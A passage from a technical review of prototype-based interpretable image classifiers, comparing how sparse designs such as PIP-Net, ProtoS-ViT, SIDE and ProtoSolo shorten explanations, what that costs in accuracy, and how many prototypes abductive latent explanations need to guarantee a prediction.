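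It is unclear how much the tree adds to ViT-NeT's accuracy. *ViTree* (Lao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that ViT-NeT scored 91.6% on the birds, compared with 91.2% for the same type of encoder without a tree. On the cars, the encoder alone scored 94.5%. *ViTree* gives ViT-NeT 95.0% there, but *ProtoS-ViT* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2024) gives it 93.6%, so the tree either raised accuracy slightly or lowered it somewhat. *ProtoPFormer* (2022) also criticises ViT-NeT for getting its interpretability mainly from the tree, which adds many parameters.

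Lao and colleagues object to soft routing in both ProtoTree and ViT-NeT because it takes away the clarity of a single path. Their own model, ViTree, has no prototypes and uses a single path in training as well as at test time. Each node picks out one patch of the photograph and uses it to refine a description of the whole image. ViTree reached 92.0% on the birds. It chooses the path by calculating the description at every leaf and comparing them all, so the choice depends on patches other than the six shown to the user. A binary tree of depth 6 also has at most 64 leaves, too few for 200 species, so a further layer has to derive the class from the selected description. Finally, ViTree mixes the tree's prediction with one that the transformer makes without the tree, in a proportion learned during training.

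## Designs that limit each prediction to a few prototypes

A decision tree keeps its explanation short by applying only a few tests to each photograph. A linear layer can also give a short explanation if nearly all the contributions to the predicted class's logit are zero, because the four or five prototypes shown then account for almost the whole logit. Several designs train the network to do this by limiting either the activations, the weights or the products of the two.

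### Assigning each patch to one prototype

*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) starts with the activations, making the prototypes compete for each patch of a photograph. In ProtoPNet, every prototype has some similarity to every photograph. PIP-Net's prototypes are output channels of the encoder instead of separate vectors. A ConvNeXt-tiny encoder has 768 of them, and a ResNet-50 has 2,048. At each patch, a softmax turns the channels' values into proportions that add up to 1, so if one prototype takes 0.95 of a patch, all the others share the remaining 0.05. A prototype's activation is its highest proportion in any patch, so it always lies between 0 and 1.

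The softmax alone could still spread a patch thinly over many prototypes. To prevent this, training gives the network two altered versions of each photograph, which a person would still consider similar, and calculates an error for each patch:

alignment error = −log(*z*′ · *z*″)

Here *z*′ and *z*″ are the patch's proportions in the two versions, and the dot means to multiply matching entries and add the products. The error is 0 if the patch is assigned entirely to the same prototype in both versions, and 0.69 if it is split evenly between the same two prototypes in both. The error would also be 0 if every patch of every photograph were assigned to a single prototype, so a second term penalises prototypes that appear nowhere in a batch of training images.

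The final layer then has to connect each class to only a few prototypes. Its weights cannot be negative. During training, PIP-Net replaces each class's score *s*, the sum of its contributions, with

training score = log(*s*² + 1)

Nauta and colleagues explain the purpose with three classes that score 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1. An ordinary softmax already gives the second class a probability of 98.3%, so training has little reason to lower the other two scores, and irrelevant prototypes can keep their connections to those classes. With the new training score, the softmax's exponential undoes the logarithm:

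probability of class *k* = (*s*(*k*)² + 1) / (sum of *s*² + 1 over all classes)

The second class now has a probability of 84.6%. Its score would have to rise to about 21 to bring that probability back to 98.3%, whereas lowering both rival classes' scores to zero would raise the probability to 95.6%. The pressure to lower the score of 2.1 is about seven times as strong as before. Removing irrelevant connections therefore helps training more than enlarging relevant ones.

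This pressure fades as a rival's score approaches zero, so the formula alone does not explain why weights become exactly zero. The ban on negative weights probably explains the rest, since a training step that would make a weight negative sets it to zero instead. At test time, PIP-Net drops the logarithm and uses *s* directly. This does not change the predicted class, and the contributions add up to the score the user sees.

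With the ConvNeXt-tiny encoder, PIP-Net reached 84.3% accuracy on the birds using 495 prototypes in total. An average prediction involved about 4 prototypes connected to the predicted class, or 10 counting those connected to any class. With a ResNet-50, it reached 82.0% using 731 prototypes, and an average prediction involved 5 for the predicted class, or 12 for all classes. These per-prediction counts include only prototypes with an activation above 0.1.

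That rule probably leaves out little of the logit. In the ConvNeXt version, 99.3% of the weights are zero, so each class is connected to about five of the 768 prototypes. A complete scoring sheet therefore has about five rows, and the count of 4 omits one or two with activations of at most 0.1. If the weights are equal and the four counted activations are near 1, the counted rows supply more than 95% of the logit, compared with 52% on ProtoPNet's woodpecker sheet. The 95% is an estimate, because the paper doesn't report logit shares.

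The six other prototypes in an average prediction support only rival classes and do not appear on the predicted class's sheet. A guarantee of the decision still has to account for them, and the one Soria and colleagues calculate does.

If PIP-Net finds no prototype that is connected to a class, every score is close to zero, and it can decline to make a prediction. Showing the user no prototypes then fully accounts for the scores. But an unfamiliar photograph doesn't always score low, because the values for each of its patches must still add up to 1 across the channels. The scores stay low only if that total goes to the 273 channels that have no connection to any class, or is spread over many channels. Nauta and colleagues tested this by setting a threshold for each class that accepted 95% of familiar photographs. The bird model then wrongly accepted 8.1% of photographs of pets and 1.1% of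 photographs of cars.

### Penalising the number of contributions

Turbé and colleagues designed ProtoS-ViT to limit how many prototypes contribute to each prediction. It uses a large vision transformer, DINOv2 ViT-L/14, as a frozen encoder, so training changes only the later layers. The model starts with 300 prototypes, which compete for each patch through a softmax, as in PIP-Net. Small filters then process each prototype's similarity map, so the activation can depend on how the prototype is distributed over the photograph and not only on its best patch. At test time, the model sets activations below 0.1 to zero. The final layer has no negative weights.

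During training, a penalty called Hoyer-Square acts on the contributions. Its main term is

(sum of the contributions)² / (sum of the squared contributions)

For *n* equal contributions, the term equals *n*. Two contributions of 4 give 64/32 = 2, and adding two contributions of 0.5 raises the result to 81/32.5, or about 2.5. The term acts as a count that gives small contributions less weight. Halving every contribution does not change it, whereas an L1 penalty would fall by half. The network can reduce the count only by making its contributions more unequal, for example by removing the two small ones. A second term keeps the contributions from growing too large.

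ProtoS-ViT reached 85.2% accuracy on the birds with 39 prototypes in total and 6 per prediction, counting only those used for the predicted class. Its score sheet shows the four prototypes that contribute most, each with a heat map and the size of its contribution. It also shows the predicted class's score and the percentage of it that comes from these four prototypes (the logit share), so the user can see how much the display omits. With six positive contributions and no negative ones, the four largest must make up at least two thirds of the logit.

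Turbé and colleagues contrast this with ST-ProtoPNet, which they criticise for using up to 40 prototypes per image while showing activation maps for only a few. They list 8,000 prototypes for its bird model, or 40 for each of 200 species, so the figure of 40 does not include the prototypes of other classes. ST-ProtoPNet's own sheet for a dog supports the criticism, since its four rows supply 5% of the score.

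The penalty is not the main reason ProtoS-ViT's explanations are short. When Turbé and colleagues replaced it with an L1 penalty on the weights, the bird model still used only 7 prototypes per prediction and 44 in total, with 84.6% accuracy. When they removed the filters and kept only each prototype's highest similarity, the model used 20 per prediction and 142 in total, with 85.4% accuracy. Both variants kept some sparsity penalty, so the experiment does not show how long the explanations would be without one.

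### Removing connections and retraining

Another approach is to train a model with many connections, delete most of them and train it again. *SIDE* (Dubovik, Struski and colleagues, 2025) applies this to InfoDisent, an earlier method that adds a layer of prototypes to a frozen image classifier. In the paper's example, a photograph from the 1,000-class ImageNet collection, InfoDisent's four strongest prototypes supply only 30% of the class score. Another 17 prototypes exceed a threshold of 0.2, and the remaining 747 fall below it. SIDE uses four prototypes for the same photograph.

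InfoDisent keeps its weights positive by taking their absolute values, so a weight that reaches zero can grow again. SIDE replaces negative weights with zero, and these weights stay at zero because the training error no longer corrects them. After the first round of training, SIDE keeps only the largest weights, up to a chosen average number per class, and retrains. A final stage trains the model to give exactly one class a probability above 0.5, because SIDE's explanation includes the prototypes of every class above that limit.

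Prototypes in SIDE can contribute negatively to a class's score even though the weights are non-negative. A prototype's activation is the strongest positive response in its channel minus the strongest negative response, so it can be below zero. SIDE converts each class's logit to a probability separately, using a sigmoid that maps 0 to 0.5. The published formula has no bias, so a rival class can fall below 0.5 only if its negative contributions outweigh its positive ones. Adding the same amount to every logit, as in the rewriting that removes negative weights from other networks, could therefore push rival classes above 0.5.

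Dubovik and colleagues report that, with a ResNet-50, SIDE's explanations are about 260 to 325 times smaller than InfoDisent's on birds, cars and dogs. On birds, for example, SIDE uses 6.3 prototypes and InfoDisent uses 2,048. This comparison counts every InfoDisent prototype, however little it contributes. In the ImageNet example, counting only those above 0.2 would reduce InfoDisent's total from 768 to 21, about five times SIDE's four. Either way, InfoDisent's four-row display leaves out 70% of the score.

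These models need retraining after the deletion to stay accurate. *ProtoQuant* (2026) describes a bird model that was 87.76% accurate with all its prototypes. With only ten per class and no retraining, accuracy fell to 67.21%, so the prediction must have changed for at least a fifth of the test photographs. A version that was pruned to ten per class and then fine-tuned was 86.07% accurate. SIDE's accuracy also dropped steeply after the deletion and recovered with retraining. The short list is a good account of the retrained model, but a list of the same length would have been a poor account of the original one.

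### One prototype per class

Peng, He and Chen (2025), in *ProtoSolo*, try to reduce the list to a single prototype. Their network has ten prototypes per class, like ProtoPNet, but only the highest activation in each class reaches the final layer. For the birds, the score is

logit of class *t* = *w*(*t*,1)·*G*(1) + *w*(*t*,2)·*G*(2) + … + *w*(*t*,200)·*G*(200)

where *G*(*k*) is the highest activation among class *k*'s prototypes. The sum still has 200 terms, so whether one prototype accounts for the logit depends on the weights. An L1 penalty pushes the other-class weights towards zero, as in ProtoPNet. Peng and colleagues report that after training, all of these were smaller than 0.005 in size and every own-class weight was above 1.

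Those limits are enough to check the claim on their main example. For a photograph of a Laysan albatross, the strongest albatross prototype has an activation of 4.99 and the albatross logit is 15.89. For the western gull, the activation is 1.92 and the logit is 5.11. In the worst case, the other 199 classes would each have an activation of 1.92 and a weight of 0.005 with the same sign. Together they would contribute 1.9 points, or 12% of the albatross's logit and 37% of the gull's. The real amounts are probably much smaller, because Peng and colleagues report that the sizes of all the other-class weights add up to approximately zero. The claim therefore holds for the logit, to a close approximation.

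The limit to a few prototypes does not hold for the decision, which depends on all 200 scores. But the design makes any single comparison easy to follow, since one row for the albatross and one for the gull account for nearly all of the 10.78-point margin.

The single row also represents a broader comparison than a row in ProtoPNet. The encoder produces 64 channels, each a grid of 7 by 7 numbers, and a ProtoSolo prototype is one of these grids. The similarity therefore depends on all 49 positions, while the picture marks only the region where the response is strongest. Moving a bird's head to a different corner of the photograph could lower the similarity even if the head looked the same. Cropping the photographs to the bird, as Peng and colleagues did, reduces this problem.

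They also measured how using one prototype per class affects accuracy. The next table gives their results on cropped photographs for ProtoSolo with a ResNet-50 encoder and for variants of ProtoPNet. "Moved" means that training replaces each prototype with its nearest match from a real training image.

| Network | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, ten per class, moved | 79.2% | 86.1% |
| ProtoPNet, ten per class, not moved | 79.8% | 89.9% |
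| ProtoPNet, one per class, moved | 72.6% | 87.7% |
| ProtoPNet, strongest of ten, moved | 72.4% | 87.4% |
| ProtoSolo, moved | 74.8% | 89.1% |
| ProtoSolo, not moved | 74.9% | 89.5% |

Counting only the strongest prototype reduced ProtoPNet's accuracy by almost 7 points on the birds but did not reduce it on the cars. ProtoSolo's larger prototypes recovered about a third of the loss on the birds. Peng and colleagues say that ProtoSolo outperformed every method they compared it with on the cars, but their own ProtoPNet without the moving step was 0.4 points more accurate. Having ten prototypes per class to choose from did not help, since a ProtoPNet with only one did just as well.

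### Complete sums that are not short

An explanation can be long even when every prototype's contribution is positive. *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (Boneh Shitrit, Kedem and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that classifies gazelles as male or female in photographs from automatic cameras. It uses a frozen DINOv3 ViT-L/16 encoder and 96 prototypes. Each prototype is a set of 4 to 12 vectors, which together can represent an irregular shape such as a curved horn.

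The vectors in a set match different patches, so two vectors for a pair of horns do not both match the clearer horn. A vector can be left out if it has no good match, perhaps because the animal is in profile and only one horn is visible. The prototype's activation is still the average over the whole set, and a vector that is left out counts as nearly zero, so leaving out difficult parts cannot raise the activation.

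The final layer has no negative weights and no bias, so Boneh Shitrit and colleagues describe each logit as an exact sum of supporting evidence. But training minimises only the classification error, with no term to limit the number of contributions. Most prototypes have a weight of zero for one of the two sexes. If every prototype supported exactly one sex, a logit would have about 48 terms, each combining the matches of up to 12 vectors. The paper ranks prototypes by how often they are the largest contributor to a prediction, but this does not show how much of any one logit the largest contributors supply.

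The model also keeps near-duplicate prototypes, including several of horns. Boneh Shitrit and colleagues see these as an advantage because they help the model find a camouflaged animal against different backgrounds. They affect the accounting for the score in the same way as the six woodpecker heads, and a display of the top rows may show horns repeatedly.

The additive layer makes bad evidence easy to find and remove. Three of the displayed prototypes represented habitat instead of the animal. After the researchers deleted these prototypes and refitted the classifier, accuracy on the 240 test photographs rose from 87.9% to 88.2%, a difference of one photograph. The original model may still have relied on the habitat prototypes, because refitting gives the remaining prototypes new weights, which could compensate for the deleted ones.

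### What sparsity costs in accuracy

Accuracies reported in different papers often depend more on the encoder than on the prototypes, so it is fairer to compare each design with an ordinary classifier that uses the same encoder.

| Design and encoder | Task | Prototypes per prediction | Accuracy | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt | PartImageNet | not reported (262 in total) | 85% | 91% |
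| SIDE, ResNet-50 | Birds, cropped | 6.3 | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| SIDE, DenseNet-121 | Birds, cropped | 5.5 | 82.0% | 81.8% |
| SIDE, SwinV2-S | ImageNet | 8.6 | 82.6% | 83.4% |
| ProtoS-ViT, DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | Birds | 6 | 85.2% | 90.5% |
| ProtoS-ViT, DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | Cars | 7 | 93.5% | 90.1% |
| ProtoS-ViT, DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | Pets | 4 | 95.2% | 96.6% |
| Part-set model, DINOv3 ViT-L/16 | Gazelles | not limited | 87.9% | 89.1% |

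(PartImageNet contains 158 classes from ImageNet. For SIDE on ImageNet, the text of the paper gives 82.8% instead of the 82.6% in its table.)

The differences range from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 3.4, and sparsity cannot be the only cause. ProtoS-ViT has trainable layers between the encoder and the prototypes, while the ordinary classifier it is compared with has a single linear layer. This may explain the gain on the cars. Nauta and colleagues did not tune PIP-Net's settings for PartImageNet. The gap for the gazelles is three photographs out of 240.

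InfoDisent is a closer comparison for SIDE, because it also classifies with prototypes but does not remove connections. On birds, cars and dogs, SIDE's accuracy with the same encoder ranged from 0.7 points below InfoDisent's to 0.2 points above it. On ImageNet, SIDE's accuracy was 1.2 points higher. SIDE can also have more prototypes than InfoDisent and uses a different training loss, so part of the ImageNet gain may come from those differences.

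Turbé and colleagues come closest to isolating sparsity, by changing only the strength of the two terms in ProtoS-ViT's penalty. These are the results on the birds:

| Main term | Second term | Accuracy | Prototypes per prediction | Prototypes in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (standard) | 0.01 (standard) | 85.2% | 6 | 39 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 85.2% | 4 | 34 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 86.0% | 8 | 51 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 86.7% | 4 | 113 |

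The most accurate version used only 4 prototypes per prediction, from a stock of 113. Accuracy rose with the total number of prototypes, not with the number used per prediction. The differences are small, though the largest, 1.5 points, is about ten times the standard deviation across four runs of the standard model (0.14). Keeping the explanation for each photograph short apparently did not reduce this model's accuracy, as long as it could keep a larger stock of prototypes. ProtoSolo's result on the birds suggests that there is a lower limit, since a single prototype per class was clearly not enough.

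### Short lists of broad or mixed prototypes

One way to shorten a list of prototypes is to let each prototype represent more than one feature. Nauta and colleagues give an example with clip art, where pictures containing the sun or a dog belong to one class and all others belong to a second. A network trained to use few prototypes may learn a single prototype that responds to both the sun and dogs. Its explanation has one row and can account for the whole logit, but that row may show a picture of the sun as the match for a dog. With two separate prototypes, the explanation would still have one row whenever only one of the two objects was present. Mixing features therefore reduces the total number of prototypes but doesn't necessarily shorten the explanation the user reads.

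To measure this mixing on bird images, Nauta and colleagues took each prototype's ten best-matching patches and calculated how often they contained the same body part, a measure called purity. Among the earlier networks, those with fewer prototypes tended to have lower purity. ProtoPNet, with 2,000 prototypes, scored 0.44, while ProtoPool and ProtoTree, with 202 each, scored 0.35 and 0.13. PIP-Net also has fewer prototypes than ProtoPNet, but it scored 0.63 with the same type of encoder, a ResNet, and 0.92 with a ConvNeXt.

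Even PIP-Net has some mixed prototypes. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that looks for prototypes whose best patches fall into separate groups. Eighteen people reviewed the ten most suspicious prototypes from a bird model, and 91.7% of their judgments were that the prototype was inconsistent. Because these were the worst cases, the result is only weak evidence about the typical prototype. Prototypes selected in the same way still had an average purity of 0.84, which would normally seem high. Purity measures only whether the patches show the same body part, so a prototype that mixes throats of two different colors can score high.

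Michalski and colleagues repaired such prototypes by copying each one and training the two copies to respond to different groups of patches. Splitting ten prototypes raised their purity from 0.84 to 0.90 and left the model's accuracy at 84.3%. It also added ten prototypes to the model, so a bird that showed both features could fill two rows instead of one. The explanations became worse by the usual measures of size, but participants rated 88.3% of the split prototypes as more consistent. On artificial birds, however, splitting more prototypes gradually reduced accuracy.

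A prototype can also be consistent but too general to explain a decision. ProtoS-ViT has 39 prototypes for 200 species, so if each species uses six, each prototype supports about 31 species on average. Turbé and colleagues found that related species, such as the different sparrows, have similar weights. The prototypes shown for one sparrow would then also be shown for the others, with similar contributions. They could explain 100% of the predicted species' score but almost none of its margin over the species with the next-highest score.

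In an extreme case, none of the rows shows the reason for the prediction. Turbé and colleagues also trained ProtoS-ViT with a medical encoder to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The model used four prototypes per image and nine in total. A clinician observed that the prototypes for pneumonia consistently lay inside the lungs and seemed to mark white regions, which are a sign of the disease. The prototypes for its absence lay outside the lungs and had no obvious clinical meaning. Turbé and colleagues suggest that these act as a bias, giving the healthy class a score that the signs of pneumonia have to exceed. This would make sense in a layer without negative weights, where those signs cannot lower the healthy class's score. The sheet for a healthy patient could then account for the entire logit but show only irrelevant regions, omitting the actual reason for the prediction, which is the lack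 of white areas in the lungs.

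## How many prototypes it takes to guarantee a decision

To guarantee a decision, an explanation has to imply a limit on the score of every rival class. A list of prototypes that accounts for the healthy class's whole logit does not rule out pneumonia, because it puts no limit on pneumonia's score. Soria and colleagues worked out how to calculate these limits from the displayed prototypes, and how many prototypes must be displayed to ensure that no rival can win.

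Soria and colleagues call the result an abductive latent explanation. In research on formal explanations, an abductive explanation is a condition that the input meets and that guarantees the classifier's output. For images, the condition usually fixes the values of certain pixels, so every image with those pixel values gets the same prediction. Soria and colleagues argue that pixels are the wrong unit for a human reader and that proofs about them take too long for realistic networks. They instead place the condition on the network's latent space, the patch vectors and activations it computes between the photograph and the logits.

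### What a list of top prototypes implies

A display of the *k* most activated prototypes also limits the activations it leaves out, which in ProtoPNet cannot fall below zero. It therefore stands for two conditions:

activation of a listed prototype = its stated value

0 ≤ activation of an unlisted prototype ≤ lowest stated value

Nobody can check every image that meets both conditions, but the final layer is linear, so one calculation per rival class is enough to show whether the explanation is sufficient:

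rival's lead = sum over all prototypes of (connection to the rival − connection to the predicted class) × activation

The rival's lead is largest when every unlisted prototype that favors the rival has the highest activation allowed and every one that favors the predicted class has zero activation. If the rival still cannot lead, the network cannot assign that class to any image that fits the explanation. The test uses only differences between the two classes' connection weights, so rewriting the weights to remove negative values does not affect it, although it does change a logit share.

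The search for an explanation starts with the most activated prototype, calculates the worst case for every rival, and eliminates the rivals that cannot win. It then adds the next most activated prototype and tests the remaining rivals again, repeating this step until none remain. Each addition fixes one more activation and lowers the cap on all the unlisted ones, so an eliminated rival still cannot win. The result is the shortest list in order of activation that passes the test.

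In an earlier workshop paper, *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues note that a user relying on the guarantee has to trust that the listed activations are the highest. The user also has to accept the encoder's description of the photograph. If the encoder mistakes a twig for a beak, the explanation still guarantees the prediction, which may be wrong.

### The test on the two penguins

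The penguin network has two classes and five prototypes, so the whole test fits in a table. A display of only the most activated prototype shows the royal beak, with an activation of 8, for both example images. But the network predicts a royal penguin for the first image (115 to 47) and an emperor penguin for the second (137 to 115).

Soria and colleagues stop at this counterexample. The last two columns of the table were calculated from their numbers by applying the test to the first image.

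| Prototype | Connection to emperor minus connection to royal | Actual activation | Worst case, one prototype listed | Worst case, two listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal beak | −10 | 8 | 8 (listed) | 8 (listed) |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 3 | 8 | 3 (listed) |
| Royal crests | −15 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Emperor beak | 10 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Black back, white belly | 2 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Emperor's lead | | −68 | 96 | −14 |

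Listing one prototype doesn't guarantee the prediction, because the emperor class could still lead by 96 points. Listing both the royal beak and the emperor neck patch does guarantee it, because the emperor class then trails by at least 14 points.

Listing the neck patch makes the explanation sufficient. The patch adds nothing to the royal logit, but listing it lowers the cap on the other three prototypes from 8 to 3. The royal beak and the royal crests have a higher logit share, 96% instead of 70%, but they don't guarantee the decision, because the same pair at 8 and 2 also fits the second image.

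To guarantee the decision on the second image, the explanation must list four of the five prototypes, compared with two for the first image. If it lists only the royal beak, the neck patch and the emperor beak, at 8, 7 and 6, the royal crests could also reach 6, and the royal class would then lead by 40 points. Adding the crests at their actual value of 2 leaves the royal class at least 20 points behind. The margin was only 22 points on the second image, compared with 68 on the first, so it left less room for uncertainty about the unlisted prototypes.

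Taken literally, the first image's explanation covers only images with a royal beak at exactly 8 and a neck patch at exactly 3, and hardly any other photograph would match both. The 14 spare points allow the more useful statement that the network predicts a royal penguin whenever the royal beak is above 6.6 and no other prototype is above 3. A large network may have fewer spare points, because the loop stops at the first list that passes.

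### Averages on seven datasets

Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class, and ran the loop on the networks' predictions. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and the two CIFAR datasets contain very small photographs of everyday objects and animals. The values in the last column were calculated on the assumption that each network kept all its prototypes.

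| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy | Prototypes needed | Correct predictions | Incorrect predictions | Share of all prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 98% | 8.8 | 8.8 | none sampled | 9% |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 90% | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 83% | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 | 41% |
| Oxford Pets | 37 | 82% | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 | 21% |
| CUB200 (birds) | 200 | 84% | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 | 12% |
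| Oxford Flowers | 102 | 72% | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 | 28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 62% | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 | 90% |

Ten prototypes are fewer than the average number needed on every dataset except MNIST. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of these networks' original explanations are misleading, meaning that they also fit images with a different prediction. The averages do not quite establish this, because a few images that need very many prototypes can raise an average a good deal. On the cars, a correct prediction needs only 12.3 prototypes on average, so ten may well be enough for many of the photographs. The conclusion is safer for the birds. In their workshop paper, which used a weaker bird network with 68% accuracy, Soria and colleagues report that ten prototypes were never enough and that the average number needed was 427.

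The scoring sheet for the red-bellied woodpecker in *This Looks Like That* helps explain why the lists are so long. The three prototypes printed on the sheet supply 16.9 of the woodpecker's 32.7 points. Suppose every prototype has a connection of 1.18 to its own class, as in the sheet's first row, and zero to all others. If the woodpecker's seven hidden prototypes contribute equally, each has an activation of 1.9. When only the three printed prototypes are fixed, the other seven count as zero in the worst case. A rival's ten prototypes must then supply fewer than 16.9 points in total, which requires capping each one's activation at 1.4.

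Extending the list down to an activation of 1.9 adds the woodpecker's hidden prototypes. A rival with ten prototypes at that cap would have about 22.6 points, which is not enough to beat the woodpecker. But the longer list also includes every prototype from the other 199 species with an activation above 1.9. Most of its rows could show parts of other birds, and copies of the same part would each take up a row.

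Incorrect predictions need longer lists than correct ones on all six datasets where the sample contained incorrect predictions. The second penguin image suggests that this is because a network that is wrong has often chosen between two classes with similar scores. Soria and colleagues propose using the length of the explanation as a sign of uncertainty. The margin between the two highest logits might work just as well and takes no search to compute, but they do not compare the two. They also suggest that these explanations help people understand a prediction only when it is correct. This would seriously limit their use, because users do not know in advance which predictions are correct.

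### Five designs on the same birds

In August 2026, Soria and colleagues extended the method to other kinds of prototype network in *Beyond L2*. Only the lowest possible activation in the top-*k* loop has to change, because it depends on the network's design. They trained five networks on the birds. Among these, ProtoPool shares a small pool of prototypes between classes, and PIP-Net makes its prototypes compete for each patch. TesNet compares vectors by cosine similarity, and the Gaussian version of ProtoPNet gives each prototype a width as well as a position.

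| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes needed (± spread) | Share of all prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 ± 218 | 16% |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 81.4% | 95 ± 211 | 4.7% |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 ± 44 | 30.5% |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 ± 156 | 2.9% |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 ± 38 | 2.3% |

(The share for ProtoPNet is arithmetic, from 2,000 prototypes.)

On average, PIP-Net needs about a seventeenth as many prototypes as ProtoPNet to guarantee a decision, at nearly the same accuracy. But the standard deviation is twice the average for PIP-Net and nearly three times the average for TesNet. Since no list can have fewer than one prototype, a standard deviation that large means that most photographs need fewer prototypes than the average and a few need far more. For example, if nine photographs in ten needed 6 prototypes and the tenth needed 126, the average would be 18 and the standard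 deviation 36. A typical PIP-Net explanation may therefore be short enough to read, but for some photographs the list needed to guarantee the decision is too long.

Training the same design again can also change the result. The ProtoPNet in this comparison needs 314 prototypes and the one in the earlier paper needed 239, although both are about 84% accurate. On the pets, the average rose from 78 to 99 even though accuracy also rose, from 82% to 89%. Retraining alone could therefore explain small differences between designs, but a ratio of 17 is too large to explain this way.

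Soria and colleagues warn against comparing the raw counts, because the networks differ in size and are unpruned. They recommend comparing the share of all prototypes instead. ProtoPool comes last by that measure, because 67 is a large part of a small pool, yet a user would have far fewer rows to read than with ProtoPNet. The share would also fall, and so look better, if a network gained a thousand prototypes that never activate and have no class connections, even though its explanations would stay the same.

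The authors conclude that networks with sparse, non-negative final layers are inherently better suited to formal guarantees. The results on the other datasets support this less than the bird results do. On the pet dataset, PIP-Net's top-*k* list needs 131 prototypes, more than ProtoPNet's 99 and the Gaussian version's 63. TesNet needs 4.4% of its prototypes, or about 16 if it has ten for each of the 37 breeds. PIP-Net does better than ProtoPNet on the pets only with a second method, which directly uses its sparse layer.

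### When the logit is exact and the decision is still open

This second method, the sparse-weight method, starts from the prototypes connected to the predicted class, so the logit share is 100% from the beginning. It then calculates an upper limit for each rival's logit, with every unlisted prototype at the maximum activation of 1. If any limit reaches the predicted class's logit, the method takes the rival with the highest limit and adds the prototype that lowers this limit most, which is the one with the largest value of

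(1 − activation) × connection to the rival

It repeats this step until every rival's limit is below the predicted class's logit. Soria and colleagues report these averages for PIP-Net:

| Dataset | Classes | Top-*k* list | Sparse-weight list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets | 37 | 131 | 30 |
| Oxford Flowers | 102 | 135 | 103 |
| Birds | 200 | 18 | about 216 |

(The last figure is arithmetic, from 28.1% of 768 prototypes.)

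In the bird network that Nauta and colleagues trained, each class has about five connected prototypes. If this network is similar, about five prototypes account for the predicted class's whole logit, but guaranteeing the decision takes about 216. The other 211 or so add nothing to that logit, and the method lists them only to rule out other classes.

The sparse-weight lists contain roughly one prototype per class on all three datasets, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose each bird species has five prototypes with equal connections, and the predicted species has four with an activation of 1 and one with an activation of 0. Its logit is then four times the connection. A rival with five unlisted prototypes could reach five times the connection. Listing one of them with an activation of 0 lowers that maximum to a tie, and listing a second such prototype rules the rival out. Ruling out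 all 199 rivals would take 398 prototypes if species shared none, but each prototype is connected to about two species, so about 200 are enough.

Most of those 200 rows would show parts that the photograph does not contain, because a rival's limit falls most when a prototype with a large connection has an activation near zero. The user would read that the bird has no red crown, no hooked beak, and so on through the other species. A prototype tree also uses absences, but it needs only eight or nine steps because each answer rules out a whole branch.

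On the birds, the top-*k* list is much shorter because no unlisted prototype can have a higher activation than the last one listed. PIP-Net gives most prototypes an activation near zero, and in Nauta and colleagues' network only about ten prototypes connected to any class exceed 0.1 in an average photograph. After about 18 entries, the limit on the remaining activations is probably so low that no other class can score high enough to win. Soria and colleagues do not explain why the same list needs 131 entries on the pets. For the birds, at least, the simplest way to guarantee the decision is to add a sentence to the display stating that no other prototype has an activation above a certain value.

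### Activations that no photograph may produce

Both methods assume that each unlisted activation can take any value within its limits, independently of the others. Real activations depend on one another. For example, two exact copies of a prototype always have the same activation, but when the methods compute the worst case for a rival, they may set one copy to the cap and the other to zero. If the set of possible activations is smaller than the test assumes, every explanation that passes is still sufficient, but a shorter one might be too. The reported sizes are therefore upper bounds on the number of prototypes a guarantee requires.

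Work on other formal explanations suggests the difference can be large. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) used background knowledge to exclude combinations of input features that cannot occur and found that this substantially shortened abductive explanations. Soria and colleagues cite this work as a model for two stricter kinds of limit, which use the distances between prototypes.

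The first kind uses the triangle inequality. If a patch vector is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from another, the patch must be between 4 and 6 from the second prototype. By ProtoPNet's formula, its similarity to the second prototype is then at most 0.06. From a top-*k* list with only the first similarity, 0.69, a reader could conclude only that the second is no higher than 0.69. If the two prototypes are exact copies, the distance between them is zero, so their similarities to the patch are equal.

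The second kind treats each known distance as the radius of a hypersphere around a prototype. A patch with two known distances lies where two spheres intersect, and the method encloses that intersection in a smaller sphere. If two prototypes are 1.6 apart and the patch is 1 away from each, it lies within 0.6 of their midpoint. Each further distance can shrink the sphere again. Both methods finish by trying to remove each entry in turn, keeping only those needed for the guarantee.

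Each pair in these explanations gives the similarity between one patch and one prototype. With 49 patches and 2,000 prototypes, a bird photograph has 98,000 pairs. The triangle method needed an average of 671 pairs for a correct prediction and all 98,000 for an incorrect one. Soria and colleagues multiply the top-*k* sizes by 49 for comparison, because if a prototype's highest similarity is 3, none of the 49 patches exceeds 3. But the user reads the highest similarity as one number, so neither 671 nor 98,000 pairs can be compared with 239 prototypes as a measure of reading effort.

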